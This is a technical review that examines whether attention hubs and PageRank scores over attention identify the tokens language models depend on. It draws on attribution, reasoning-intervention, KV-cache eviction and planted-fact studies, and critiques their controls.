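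One example question, about an American football game, asks for the length of Neil Rackers's shortest field goal. The passage mentions three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. The head with the highest coefficient attended strongly to details relevant to the answer, whereas average attention was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using news summaries and three sets of questions about documents. They measured how much the probability of an answer fell when they removed the five top-ranked parts of the text, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. AT2 beat average attention and gradients on both measures, and performed about as well as a method that fits new scores for each prompt by testing many deletions. Average attention did particularly badly on Phi-3.5-mini because of how it combined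 the heads, which did contain useful information.

Coefficients trained on general instructions worked nearly as well as those trained on the task itself, which makes the computation needed for training easier to justify. Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, while the prompt-by-prompt method needs at least 32 runs for each new prompt to reach similar quality. AT2 therefore makes up for its training runs after about 2,000 prompts at most. On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two passages among many, keeping only the passages that AT2 ranked highest improved the model's answers.

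*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason about images. For each attention head, it averages the attention from a span of generated text to an image region. It then uses these averages, 1,152 of them for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, to predict the effect of removing that region.

Both methods use direct attention from the generated text, so neither needs PageRank. A researcher could still use learned coefficients to choose the heads for an attention graph. But some coefficients may be negative, and a random walk can't follow an edge with a negative probability, so the graph would have to leave out the heads with negative coefficients. It would therefore omit attention that AT2 counts against a token.

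## Interventions on hub tokens during reasoning

Many language models generate written reasoning before they answer. Each new token can attend to this reasoning as well as to the prompt, so a hub may be a token the model generated rather than one from the prompt. Disturbing such a hub can show what the model relies on while it reasons, but it gives only indirect evidence about which input tokens the answer depends on.

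Researchers have tested hubs of this kind in four studies, but they never ran PageRank on raw attention and then disturbed the top-ranked input tokens. The studies therefore don't test the claim exactly as stated.

### Silencing nodes in GraphGhost

*GraphGhost* is the only one of the four to use PageRank, but its graph contains estimates of how much tokens contributed to the model's output instead of attention weights. The method replaces the feed-forward network in each layer with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the original with only a few features active at a time. A tracing program then estimates how much each token at each layer contributed to the model's choice of a token, working backwards from the final answer through the model's own text to the question. This takes between half an hour and three hours per problem on one GPU, whereas attention is appealing because it takes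 little compute.

The final graph merges many problems, and each node is a token at a particular layer, such as "the" at layer 26. That node covers every "the" at that layer, whether in the question or in the model's own text, so the hubs mix input tokens with tokens the model wrote. Before running PageRank, the researchers reversed the edges into the output layer so that score flows from the output back to the nodes that influenced it.

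They then silenced top-ranked nodes by setting their vectors to zero, and used another language model to judge whether the output still meant the same. The table shows how often the meaning changed, averaged over the nodes in each group. The last two columns, calculated for this report, leave out the most influential node in each group and assume that each average covers ten nodes silenced one at a time.

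| Model | Ranks 1–10 | Ranks 11–20 | Ranks 1–10, strongest left out | Ranks 11–20, strongest left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58% | 38% | 54% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 34% | 40% | 28% |
| Llama-8B | 28% | 25% | 22% | 22% |

The ranking separated stronger nodes from weaker ones in the two small Qwen models. In Llama-8B, the difference disappeared without the strongest node in each group. Intervening on the strongest node, the space token at layer 31, changed the output in 84% of cases.

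The researchers did not silence random nodes or nodes of matching frequency as controls, and both controls are needed. The top nodes are mostly spaces, periods, colons, "0" and "the". Silencing a common token wipes out vectors at many positions, so frequency alone could produce a large effect.

Layer depth may also explain the difference in effect. Silencing the period at one layer at a time in Qwen3-0.6B changed the output more often in the upper layers. In that model's rankings for MAWPS, a set of arithmetic word problems, the first ten nodes lie at layer 25.8 on average and the next ten at 24.1. The gap is the same size in Qwen2.5-1.5B (26.6 against 24.9) but much smaller in Llama-8B (30.9 against 30.5), where the difference in effect is also small. Three models are too few to settle this, but a comparison with random nodes from the same layers would have tested it.

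The rankings also vary little with the task. "The" and the comma are near the top for both yes-or-no questions and science questions. Formatting may explain the differences that do occur. For example, the top node for MAWPS in Qwen3-0.6B is "0", and whole numbers in these problems appear as "7.0" and "6.0".

The effects varied from case to case. With "the" silenced at layer 20, the model switched from English to Chinese partway through an answer and continued with the same content. With "the" silenced at layer 27, it repeated the phrase "Sharper Information" in a loop. In a third case, the model had counted eight scissors as crayons and answered 19, but with the period silenced at layer 25, it gave the right answer, 17. The first two cases are language failures that would be just as harmful on any other task.

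The same study also tested input tokens, but without using PageRank. The researchers kept only the highest-ranked prompt tokens and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. Tokens chosen by tracing did better than tokens chosen by attention or at random. On mathematics, attention did about as well as random choice. However, the attention score was an average over all heads in the final layer only, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that such averages can hide the heads that locate the answer.

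### Tracing flow from the question to the answer

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) work directly with attention weights in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*. Their method, FlowTracer, estimates how much of the question's influence on the answer passes through each token. Its edges run from key to query, which means from earlier tokens to later ones, and it has no random jumps.

Take three tokens: one in the question, one in the model's working and one that is the answer. Suppose that the working token gives 0.5 of its attention to the question token. The answer gives 0.2 to the question token and 0.6 to the working token. FlowTracer ignores the attention that tokens give to themselves. It first computes h, the combined strength of all paths from a token to the answer:

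h(answer) = 1

h(working) = 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

h(question) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5

It then reweights the edge from each token i to each later token k:

W′ᵢₖ = Wᵢₖ h(k) / h(i)

The edge from the question to the working token becomes 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.6, and the direct edge from the question to the answer becomes 0.2 × 1 / 0.5 = 0.4. The edge from the working token to the answer becomes 1. Each token's outgoing weights now sum to 1, and 60% of the flow from the question passes through the working token. If the answer did not attend to the working token, the working token's h would be 0 and it would receive no flow, however strongly it attended to the question.

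This design removes one of PageRank's problems, because a sink at the first token cannot build up score when no edge leads into it. A period in the middle of the text can still build up score, because it attends to earlier tokens and receives attention from later ones. A token's position also still affects its score. If every token spread its attention evenly over the earlier ones, the score of a token in the response would be proportional to 1/k, where k is its position counted from the start of the prompt. With a 100-token question and a 200-token response, the first token of the response would score about three times as high as the last. Dong and colleagues do not correct for this, but the hubs they found recur throughout the response, so position cannot be the whole explanation.

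Those hubs are mostly punctuation, line breaks, recurring variable names and mathematical operators. Nouns and verbs tend to score low.

To test the scores, Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-4B solve 500 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They cut each response at a random point, blocked attention to 20% of the tokens the model had written before the cut, and let the model continue.

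| Blocked tokens | Answer changed | Correctness changed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest 20% by flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random 20% | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest 20% by flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

The score clearly picks out tokens that the model has trouble doing without. The difference between the two columns is puzzling, though, because an answer that changes without any change in correctness must have been wrong both times. In the first row, this would apply to 31% of cases. Either the model originally got many of these fairly easy problems wrong, or the count of changed answers includes differences in format. The second column is the safer measure, but Dong and colleagues counted a response as incorrect if they could not extract an answer from it, so a response that became incoherent and never finished would add to the total.

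### Lost information or general disruption

Dong and colleagues conclude that hubs carry information critical to the reasoning. But blocking many delimiters, such as periods and line breaks, might disrupt generation regardless of what the model stores at them.

The examples fit both readings. In one problem, Julie has read 36 pages of a 120-page book and wants to read half of the rest, which is 42 pages. With the hubs blocked, the model wrote that the book's number of pages "is not given" and answered 120. It seems to have lost a fact, as would happen if the hubs stored facts. In the other problem, Tim cycles 400 miles at 25 miles per hour, which takes 16 hours. With the hubs blocked, the model wrote that he "rides 25 times every day" and works for "6 hours and 2 minutes", and answered 3. This looks more like a general breakdown. The model still answered both problems correctly when the low-flow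 tokens were blocked.

The comparison with random tokens doesn't show which reading is right. The hubs are mostly delimiters and symbols, so a random 20% of tokens contains fewer of these, and the lowest 20% fewer still. The three rows of the table would therefore be in the same order even if every blocked delimiter did equal harm. Dong and colleagues did not run the matched control, which would block an equal number of low-flow delimiters.

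A swap would be even more informative. A researcher could replace the stored vectors of the periods in the solution to the problem about Julie's book with those from an otherwise identical problem about a 200-page book. If the answer moved from 42 towards 82, the periods would be carrying the number of pages. If the answer stayed at 42 or the text became incoherent, they probably would not be.

Nouns and verbs with low scores in FlowTracer may be dispensable in the reasoning, but the scores also don't show whether the same words are dispensable in the prompt. A noun in the response often repeats one in the question, which the model can presumably still read, so blocking the repetition would do little harm even if the original noun is task-critical.

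### Replacing tokens and resampling sentences

Blocking attention puts a model in a state that may never have occurred in training. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* by replacing tokens with other plausible ones. Their hubs, called anchors, are the response tokens that receive the most attention from later tokens, averaged over the heads that attend furthest back. This measures only direct attention, whereas PageRank also follows chains of attention.

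Li and colleagues forced the model to write each of its most likely candidates at an anchor, one at a time, and continue from there. They measured the overlap between the new text and the original as the number of content words in both divided by the number in either. On 70 GSM8K problems, the overlap averaged 0.534 at anchors and 0.631 at tokens that drew little attention, and it was lower at anchors in 87% of trials. Some replacements changed the solution strategy or turned a right answer into a wrong one.

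However, the main measure compares wording, and two texts can share few words and still reach the same answer. A second difficulty is that anchors tend to lie near points where the model's predictions are uncertain. Li and colleagues identified "preplan" tokens, which start a new phrase and at which the model attends further back than usual. The entropy of the model's predictions was about 50% above average at these tokens. Of the anchors, 53% fell on or just after a preplan token, against 37% expected by chance.

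Changing a word has more effect where the text could have gone several ways. After "by the", the word "way" is almost certain, and a model made to write something else may soon return to its original course. At the start of a new step, a different first word can lead to a different method. If an anchor falls at such a point, changing it could alter the later text a lot even if later tokens did not attend to it especially. A comparison with equally uncertain tokens that draw little attention would separate the effect of attention from the effect of uncertainty.

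In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied whole sentences, again ones the model had written. They used 20 solutions to ten hard mathematics problems, averaging 144 sentences each, from the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 from the point just before it. From the second set, they kept only continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original. A sentence is important if the two sets lead to different final answers. This is the cleanest intervention in the four studies because the model always continues from ordinary text it generated itself.

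In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four and got 20, which wrongly counts a leading zero. It then wrote that it could convert the number to decimal instead, and this sentence sharply raised its chance of reaching the right answer, 19. Across the solutions, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had more effect on the answer than sentences that carried out calculations.

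To compare this with attention, Bogdan and colleagues looked for "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. These heads attended most to sentences in which the model planned, expressed doubt or checked its work, and little to calculations. The match with importance is only partial, because the checks had little effect on the final answer.

The attention an individual sentence drew from receiver heads was only weakly correlated with its effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling (rank correlation 0.22, or about 5% of the variation in rank). The correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 solutions, so it is probably real, but using attention to pick out the important sentences would lead to many mistakes.

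Even this weak link may partly reflect position and punctuation. Bogdan and colleagues point out that an early sentence competes with fewer others for attention, while a late one is closer to the sentences that attend to it. They reduced the effect of closeness by ignoring pairs of nearby sentences, but did not correct for the weaker competition early on. They also averaged attention over all the tokens in a sentence. Punctuation makes up a larger share of the tokens in a short sentence such as "Hmm, let's see", which could raise the average for expressions of doubt.

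Bogdan and colleagues also compared blocking with resampling. They blocked attention to each sentence in turn and measured how much the model's predictions for later sentences changed. These effects had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking isolates the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas resampling includes indirect effects. Still, the low correlation shows that a large effect from blocking, as in the FlowTracer test, does not necessarily mean that different content in the same place would have changed the outcome.

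A last experiment removed receiver heads from the model. Removing the 512 most selective of its 1,920 heads lowered accuracy from 64% to 28%, while removing a comparison set with the same number of heads in each layer lowered it to 37%. The two sets overlapped in a few late layers, where most heads were among the 512. Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter more than others, but the experiment did not test whether this is because of the sentences they attend to.

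### Extra weight on hubs in training

Li and colleagues and Dong and colleagues each used their scores to improve training. The standard method, GRPO, has a model attempt each problem several times. It then makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely, weighting every token in an attempt equally. Both groups multiplied the weight of selected tokens by 1.5. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-8B, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens. The figures can be compared across the two papers because both report the same results for training without extra weights and with randomly assigned extra weights.

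| Tokens with extra weight | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 39.4% |
| Random | 39.6% |
| Anchors | 42.1% |
| Anchors and preplan tokens | 43.2% |
| FlowTracer, top 20% | 40.1% |
| FlowTracer, top 40% | 43.4% |
| FlowTracer, top 60% | 40.2% |
| FlowTracer, bottom 40% | 37.8% |

Both scores evidently identify tokens useful for training, since random weights barely helped and extra weight on the lowest-ranked tokens did harm. The size of the gain is less certain. FlowTracer's advantage falls from 4.0 points to less than one when 20% or 60% of tokens are selected instead of 40%, and Dong and colleagues compared these shares on the same benchmarks they used to report the result.

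Following chains of attention added little. FlowTracer beat the combination of anchors and preplan tokens by 0.2 points both here and in the smaller Qwen3-4B. With responses of up to 8,192 tokens, its lead in the smaller model was 1.3 points. Dong and colleagues report a larger advantage over attention, 43.4% against 41.3%, but their attention baseline has the same figures that Li and colleagues give for preplan tokens alone. Li and colleagues select those tokens by changes in how far back the model attends, not by how much attention the tokens receive.

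Delimiters account for most of the benefit. In Qwen3-4B, average accuracy was 37.1% with equal weights and 39.4% with FlowTracer's full selection. Giving extra weight only to high-flow delimiters produced 38.8%, about three quarters of the gain, while giving it only to high-flow content words produced 37.6%. Dong and colleagues did not test randomly chosen delimiters, so part of the gain could come from emphasizing the boundaries between steps, regardless of flow.

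*Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* claims that attention helps locate influential positions in a generated text, and says that it is not a complete causal account of the reasoning. The paper's summary for ICML 2026 makes a broader claim, that the method focuses learning on "the moments that actually matter". The narrower claim fits the evidence better. This kind of training changes how likely the model is to write each token of its response, so the extra weight never falls on the prompt. A token can also be a good target for training because the model chooses its next step there, even if no later token needs the information it holds. Higher accuracy after such training is therefore no evidence that hubs in the prompt are critical to the task.

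## Keeping only high-scoring tokens in the model's memory

A model's KV cache takes up a lot of memory on long texts. Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025), in *Expected Attention*, put it at about 320 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model that has read a million tokens. Many methods therefore evict most entries and keep the ones that score highest on some measure. This gives a practical test of whether hubs are the tokens that matter, because if they are, a model that keeps only their entries should still answer correctly. Much of this work assumes that hubs matter. *KVCompose* (2025), for example, starts from the hypothesis that tokens with consistently high attention have more influence on the model's behavior.

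### Heavy hitters and SnapKV

Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *H2O*, added up the attention each token had received and called the top scorers "heavy hitters". With a fifth of the cache, split between heavy hitters and recent tokens, OPT-30B scored 84% on COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect. It scored 85% with the full cache and 48% with recent tokens alone. Heavy hitters alone did not match the full cache either. *ZipCache* (2024) points out that the sum also favors early tokens. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SnapKV*, count only the attention from the last few tokens of the prompt, which often contain the question. The selected positions changed when they gave different instructions for the same document. SnapKV also keeps the neighbors of top-scoring tokens, since a model left with only the top ones might recall the country code of a phone number and invent the rest.

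### How PRKV scores tokens

Kim and Park's PRKV method applies personalised PageRank to attention in current text-generating models. It scores tokens separately in each part of the cache, with a damping factor of 0.85 and only three iterations. This keeps the walks short, which limits their drift towards the start of the text.

Among the tokens where jumps can land, the most recent quarter get double weight, so they receive 40% of all jumps.

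The method has two variants, which use different graphs. The first uses a small graph of the 64 or 128 most recent tokens and one "landmark" from each 64-token stretch of earlier text. The landmark is the token whose key is least like the average key. Edges run from query to key under the usual causal mask. All tokens outside the graph get a PageRank of zero. In a 4,096-token prompt with a window of 128, the graph contains 190 tokens. Removing 90% of the cache leaves room for about 410 tokens, so more than half of the kept tokens must come from outside the graph, and PageRank cannot rank those because they all score zero.

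The second variant, PRKV-GLB, covers every token in the cache. It links two tokens if the same recent queries attend to both:

Sᵢⱼ = Σ_q A_qi A_qj

Here q runs over the queries in the recent window, and A_qi is the attention weight from q to token i. Dividing each row of S by its sum gives the walk's transition probabilities. These edges have no causal direction, so the walk has no built-in drift towards earlier tokens, though it still visits tokens that receive heavy attention more often.

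Both variants then multiply by the length of the value vector:

score = (π + ε) × ‖v‖

where ε is a small constant. A token outside the small graph has π = 0, so its score is ε‖v‖ and value size alone decides its rank.

Finally, PRKV always keeps the first four tokens, whatever their score. A formula in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) helps to explain why it needs this rule. If a head gives a token the attention weight A, and its output is o, deleting the token and rescaling the other weights changes the output by

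A(o − v) / (1 − A)

A token therefore has little effect if it gets little attention or if its value is close to what the head already outputs. Deleting a sink with a weight of 0.9 and a value of zero makes the head's output ten times as long, which could easily disrupt the model. Yet the sink's PRKV score would be zero, and without the rule it would be among the first tokens deleted.

### The diagnostic

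Kim and Park justify choosing PageRank with the analysis of later attention described earlier. They ranked only the tokens in a recent window, at 25 points in each of five 4,096-token excerpts from Paul Graham's essays. In the layer they highlight, PageRank beat direct attention, recency, token frequency and chance, and evicting tokens by PageRank changed the model's output least.

The comparison with direct attention is uneven because the direct score used attention from a single query, while PageRank also used the attention among all the tokens in the window. Some of PageRank's advantage may come from pooling more queries, not from following chains. Kim and Park did not include a sum of attention over the same queries, which would have separated the two effects. The diagnostic also differs from PRKV, because its jumps followed attention and PRKV's follow recency.

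### Results on long texts

The table gives scores with 90% of the cache removed. LongBench averages 16 tasks, such as answering questions about documents, summarizing and completing code. RULER-4K averages 13 artificial tasks on texts of about 4,000 tokens, many of which ask for a fact hidden in the text. SnapKV and TOVA rank tokens by direct attention. Expected Attention, which uses no graph, uses the statistics of the model's queries to estimate how much attention each token will get from future queries. It then multiplies this estimate by the length of the token's value vector.

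| | LongBench, Llama-3.1-8B | LongBench, Qwen3-8B | LongBench, Gemma-3-12B | RULER-4K, Qwen3-8B | RULER-4K, Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 45.35 | 47.27 | 49.79 | 95.37 | 95.28 |
| SnapKV | 33.23 | 35.09 | 37.27 | 23.35 | 33.54 |
| TOVA | 33.96 | 36.60 | 38.39 | 24.78 | 25.18 |
| Expected Attention | 35.79 | 37.19 | 36.81 | 58.85 | 66.13 |
| PRKV (small graph) | 36.88 | 37.59 | 35.82 | 58.47 | 66.02 |
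| PRKV-GLB | 36.32 | 39.09 | 37.55 | 59.18 | 67.46 |

One of the PRKV variants comes first in four of the five columns, usually by a small margin. In the fifth, LongBench with Gemma, TOVA comes first and the small-graph variant does worse than SnapKV. On RULER with Qwen3-8B, PRKV-GLB beats Expected Attention by 0.33 points, but both score more than 36 points below the full cache. Devoto and colleagues report a higher score of 65.4 for their own method, Expected Attention, on the same model and test when it lets some heads keep more tokens than others.

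PRKV-GLB did best when it evicted tokens while a model reasoned. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, it matched the full-cache accuracy of 52.4% with the cache limited to an eighth of the maximum response length. Expected Attention reached 46.0% and the small-graph variant reached 47.4%.

Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In one RULER task, the model must find one item among many similar ones. Qwen3-8B scored 100 on it with a full cache but only 5 to 6 with half the cache removed, under either variant, while its average over all tasks stayed above 86. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, also with half the cache removed, the small-graph variant had more trouble with facts in the first 10% of the text, while PRKV-GLB was steadier across positions. Kim and Park suggest that the small-graph variant's landmarks may represent these early facts poorly, which is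 plausible with only one landmark for every 64 tokens.

On LongBench, Llama-3.1-8B's average score rose from 45.35 to 47.47 when the small-graph variant removed half the cache. The whole rise came from TREC, the question-sorting task, where the score went from 29 to 65. The higher average is therefore not evidence that the method found the tokens that matter across tasks.

### How much comes from PageRank

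On the global graph, PageRank turns out to be very close to a simple count of attention. Add up the links of token i:

Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ = Σ_q A_qi Σⱼ A_qj = Σ_q A_qi

The last step holds because each query's weights sum to 1. As in PR-XAI's graph, the links are equally strong in both directions, so without jumps each token's score is proportional to the total attention it receives from the recent queries, which SnapKV also measures. All jumps in PRKV-GLB land in the recent window. With a window of 64 tokens, they give each recent token a score of at least 0.0019, about 19 times the average in a 10,000-token text. This strongly favors keeping the window, which SnapKV always does.

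Kim and Park's ablations on Qwen3-8B fit this derivation. The table shows LongBench averages, which compare with 47.27 for the full cache.

| Score used to choose tokens | 50% removed | 75% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | 45.12 | 41.90 | 35.09 |
| PageRank alone, global graph | 45.02 | 41.86 | 35.93 |
| Value size alone | 48.53 | 44.66 | 35.17 |
| PageRank and value size, ε = 0.000001 | 45.49 | 42.53 | 37.03 |
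| PageRank and value size, ε = 0.001 | 48.81 | 45.84 | 39.09 |

PageRank alone differs from SnapKV by at most 0.1 points until 90% of the cache is removed, when the difference is 0.8. Value size alone does much better than either at 50% and 75% removal. Adding PageRank to value size gains 0.3 points at 50% removal, 1.2 at 75% and 3.9 at 90%, so attention does contribute when very little of the cache is kept. But Kim and Park did not try multiplying SnapKV's count by value size with the same constant. Since PageRank alone and SnapKV perform so similarly, that simpler score might well match the combination with PageRank.

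The constant ε, described as a numerical stabilizer, also changes how much PageRank affects a token's score. LongBench texts average about 10,000 tokens, so the average PageRank is about 0.0001, a tenth of the larger ε in the table. With that ε, most tokens' scores depend almost entirely on value size. With the tiny ε, PageRank affects every token's score, and the LongBench score at 50% removal drops by 3.3 points.

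In the small-graph variant, PageRank alone scored 41.24, 37.42 and 32.86 at the three levels. This is a poor test of PageRank, because without value size nearly all the tokens outside the graph tie with a score of zero.

Longer walks brought no clear benefit. At 90% removal, PRKV-GLB scored 39.15 with two steps, 39.09 with three and 38.79 with ten. The ablations do not include a one-step walk, which would show whether indirect attention helps. *Every Cache Entry Earns Its Place* (2026) also spreads attention over several steps, starting from the question, but weights indirect attention at only 0.3 and direct attention at 0.7.

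Kim and Park did not test jumps that land evenly on all tokens, so the effect of recency can only be inferred from results on individual tasks. In one LongBench task, LCC, the model must predict the next line of a code file, and the latest lines are likely to be the most useful. With 90% of the cache removed, Llama-3.1-8B scored 47.28 on LCC with small-graph PRKV and 33.60 with Expected Attention, which has no preference for recent tokens. This gap accounts for 0.86 points of PRKV's 1.09-point lead in the LongBench average. With Qwen3-8B, when LCC is excluded, small-graph PRKV averages 36.1, behind Expected Attention at 36.8, while PRKV-GLB stays ahead at 37.4. However, *ECOKV* (2026) reports that protecting only a few recent tokens, or even just one, can give substantially better results than protecting more of them.

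Kim and Park always protected the first four tokens from removal, so the effect of that rule is unknown. Scoring tokens by value size alone probably depends on the rule most, because attention sinks tend to have small value vectors and so score low.

### A sufficient set and its members

When a model still answers correctly after eviction, the entries it kept were enough, but some of them may not have been needed. Compression results can therefore support a claim about recall, but they provide almost no evidence about precision. Even the evidence on recall is indirect, because a kept entry may hold a copy of what an evicted one contained.

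Ranking tokens one by one can also produce a poor set. According to *Beyond Mean Attention* (2026), the tokens with the highest average attention are often near-duplicates, so a small cache fills up with copies of one passage and loses evidence from elsewhere. *A Probabilistic Interpretation of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) proves that finding the best set is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

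A wrong answer after eviction is also ambiguous, because the timing of eviction has a large effect. *When to Evict, Not What to Keep* (2026) kept SnapKV's scores unchanged but let Llama-3.1-8B generate a few tokens before evicting. With a 128-entry cache, the average score on 16 LongBench tasks rose by at least 3.9 points and came within 0.16 points of the full cache's score. Perhaps the first generated tokens had already picked up the information needed for the answer. Either way, a bad ranking alone can't explain SnapKV's usual drop in score in that setting.

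Average scores can hide errors that compression introduces. In *KVDiagnosis* (2026), four methods had average scores within 0.3 points of the full cache under light compression, but the share of correct answers that became wrong ranged from 0.8% to 2.0%. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) found that when a prompt contains several instructions, eviction removes far more of some instructions than of others, and the model then follows the heavily evicted ones badly.

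### When the question comes after eviction

The most serious losses occur when the model must compress its cache before it receives the question. *KVzip* (2025) tested SnapKV on SQuAD passages that each came with several questions. Accuracy was high when SnapKV compressed the passage separately for each question, but fell significantly when it reused the cache compressed for the first one. Evidently, the tokens that mattered for one question were not enough to answer the others. As *TaskPress* (2026) notes, a system that relies on the question to compress its cache must therefore store the full cache or process the text again for each question.

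In *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this loss directly. They wrote 100 conversations of 30 rounds in which a user mentions two personal facts in passing, such as a penicillin allergy, among everyday requests. The last message asks about one of the facts. Qwen2.5-7B kept 20% of its cache, and the two conditions differed only in whether the eviction method had access to the question. The table shows how often the model recalled the facts. It also includes a simpler test, in which the facts stood out more from the surrounding text.

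| Method | Simple test, question visible | Simple test, question hidden | Conversations, question visible | Conversations, question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| SnapKV | 0.975 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| H2O | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.085 | 0.00 |

SnapKV's results with the question visible are good evidence that attention from a question can identify the tokens needed to answer it, at least in this model. In Qwen3-8B, whose attention is more diffuse, SnapKV recalled only 7% of the facts in the simple test even with the question visible. When the question was hidden, attention was a weak or misleading guide to the facts. H2O ranked them at about the 70th percentile on average, and SnapKV ranked them at the 38th, below the 50th expected by chance.

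Zhu and colleagues did not test PageRank. Kim and Park did, and their RULER results also come from compressing the text before the model sees the question. With 90% of the cache removed, SnapKV scored about 6 on each of the three tasks with a single hidden fact. PRKV-GLB scored 99.6, 91.4 and 6.8, and Expected Attention scored 99.4, 93.6 and 5.0. The two better methods both use the value-size factor, which may pick out a fact that is unlike its surroundings. That would also explain why both fail when many similar items surround the right one, because nothing distinguishes it until the model sees the question.

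Zhu and colleagues attribute the low recall to the small budget rather than to the scores. Their conversations fill about 161 blocks of eight tokens, and a 20% budget keeps 32. The sinks and the most recent text take about 25 of these, which leaves about seven to fill by score. H2O ranked the blocks containing the facts between 16th and 59th, so it discarded them. Recall rose to 0.43 when the model kept 40% of its cache, 0.80 at 60% and 0.965 at 80%, but at 80% compression saved little memory.

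The budget can't be the whole explanation, though. In the simple test, SnapKV recalled 97.5% of the facts at the same 20% budget when its scores could use the question, so a few free places are enough if the ranking is good. When another language model guessed the question in advance instead, recall was only 0.09.

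## Tests in which the task-critical tokens are known in advance

A researcher who plants a fact in a long text, or writes a puzzle with one solution, knows before the model runs which tokens determine the correct answer, and can then check whether attention points to them. None of the studies below computes PageRank on a text-generating model's attention and scores the ranking against known evidence. Most measure attention from the generated answer or from the last token of the prompt, so they provide only indirect evidence about PageRank.

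### Retrieval heads

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) tests individual attention heads by hiding a sentence in a long, unrelated document and asking a question that the model can answer by repeating the sentence. Each time the model writes a word from the sentence, a head scores a hit if its largest attention weight is on that word in the document. Fewer than 5% of the heads in each model scored hits regularly, and in Llama-2-7B a core of 12 heads did so whatever the surrounding text. Switching off these "retrieval heads" made models miss the sentence and invent an answer, while switching off random other heads did little harm. This comparison is needed because the study selected the heads for their hits, so the hits alone would prove little.

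Averaging attention over all heads can hide a critical word that only a few heads attend to. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads. If 12 of them each give the word 80% of their attention and the rest give it none, its average share is 0.94%, and a period that gets 1% in every head ranks above it. A researcher could build the attention graph from retrieval heads only, but finding those heads requires a set of prompts with known answers.

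### Facts that the model fails to mention

Copying a sentence is an easy case because the question usually identifies the sentence. *Attention Reveals More Than Tokens* (Zhang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles that require two facts. In one, a statement gives Nancy's age as 92, another says that Quinn is 77 years younger than Nancy, and the question asks for Quinn's age. The question doesn't mention Nancy, so the model has to work out that it needs her age. In long texts, models often failed to recall this kind of indirect fact. In one failure examined in the paper, the first words of the model's reasoning attended to both statements, but the reasoning never stated one of them.

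They built a retrieval method on this observation. It splits the text into clauses at punctuation marks and scores each clause by the attention it gets from the model's written reasoning, averaged over all heads in the last quarter of the layers. To exclude sinks, it drops any clause that contains one of the 50 most attended tokens for at least 99% of the reasoning tokens. It then adds the ten highest-scoring clauses to the prompt, and the model answers again. The table gives accuracy on texts of about 32,000 tokens, and each score is based on 100 questions. MuSiQue, like HotpotQA, consists of questions that require facts from several documents.

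| Model | Planted facts, before | Planted facts, after | MuSiQue, before | MuSiQue, after | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14% | 57% | 18% | 23% | 58% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 81% | 29% | 45% | 68% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28% | 40% | 23% | 18% | 54% | 48% |

With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so most of the differences on the two realistic tests could be due to chance. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B's 16-point gain on MuSiQue.

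The planted facts show the largest gain, but they are easy to spot because each one sits in unrelated text and comes with a phrase that labels it a "special magic message". Each puzzle involves two people who matter and six who don't, so the ten retrieved clauses can probably include every planted statement. Attention would then only have to separate the planted statements from the filler, not the two critical ones from the distractors.

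A control experiment supports this reading. Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with 150 random words and scored the clauses by the attention from those words. Llama-3.2-3B still reached 48% at 32,000 tokens, keeping about four fifths of the gain from 14% to 57%. The random words come after the question and can pick up information from it, so the result does not rule out that their attention responds to relevance. Adding ten planted statements chosen at random would have been a more informative control.

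The choice of query tokens also affected the score. Averaged over all text lengths, Llama-3.2-3B scored 74% when the attention came from all of its reasoning and 62% when it came from the first ten tokens. It scored 79% with the ten tokens whose predictions changed most when the model lost access to the text. This favors personalised PageRank over ordinary PageRank, because uniform jumps give every token in the prompt equal weight.

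### Graph problems written as text

In *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning*, Loveland, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) turned parts of citation networks into text. Each line gives a node's label and its neighbors, for example that node 5 is labeled "Theory" and is linked to node 10. The task is to find the most common label among one node's neighbors, so the neighbors' labels are the critical tokens and the labels of nodes further away are distractors.

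Loveland and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B on 1,000 nodes. They measured attention from the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and ranked each neighbor's label among all the tokens by that attention. They used one late layer and only the quarter of its heads with the strongest query-key matches, because pooling all heads can obscure the effect.

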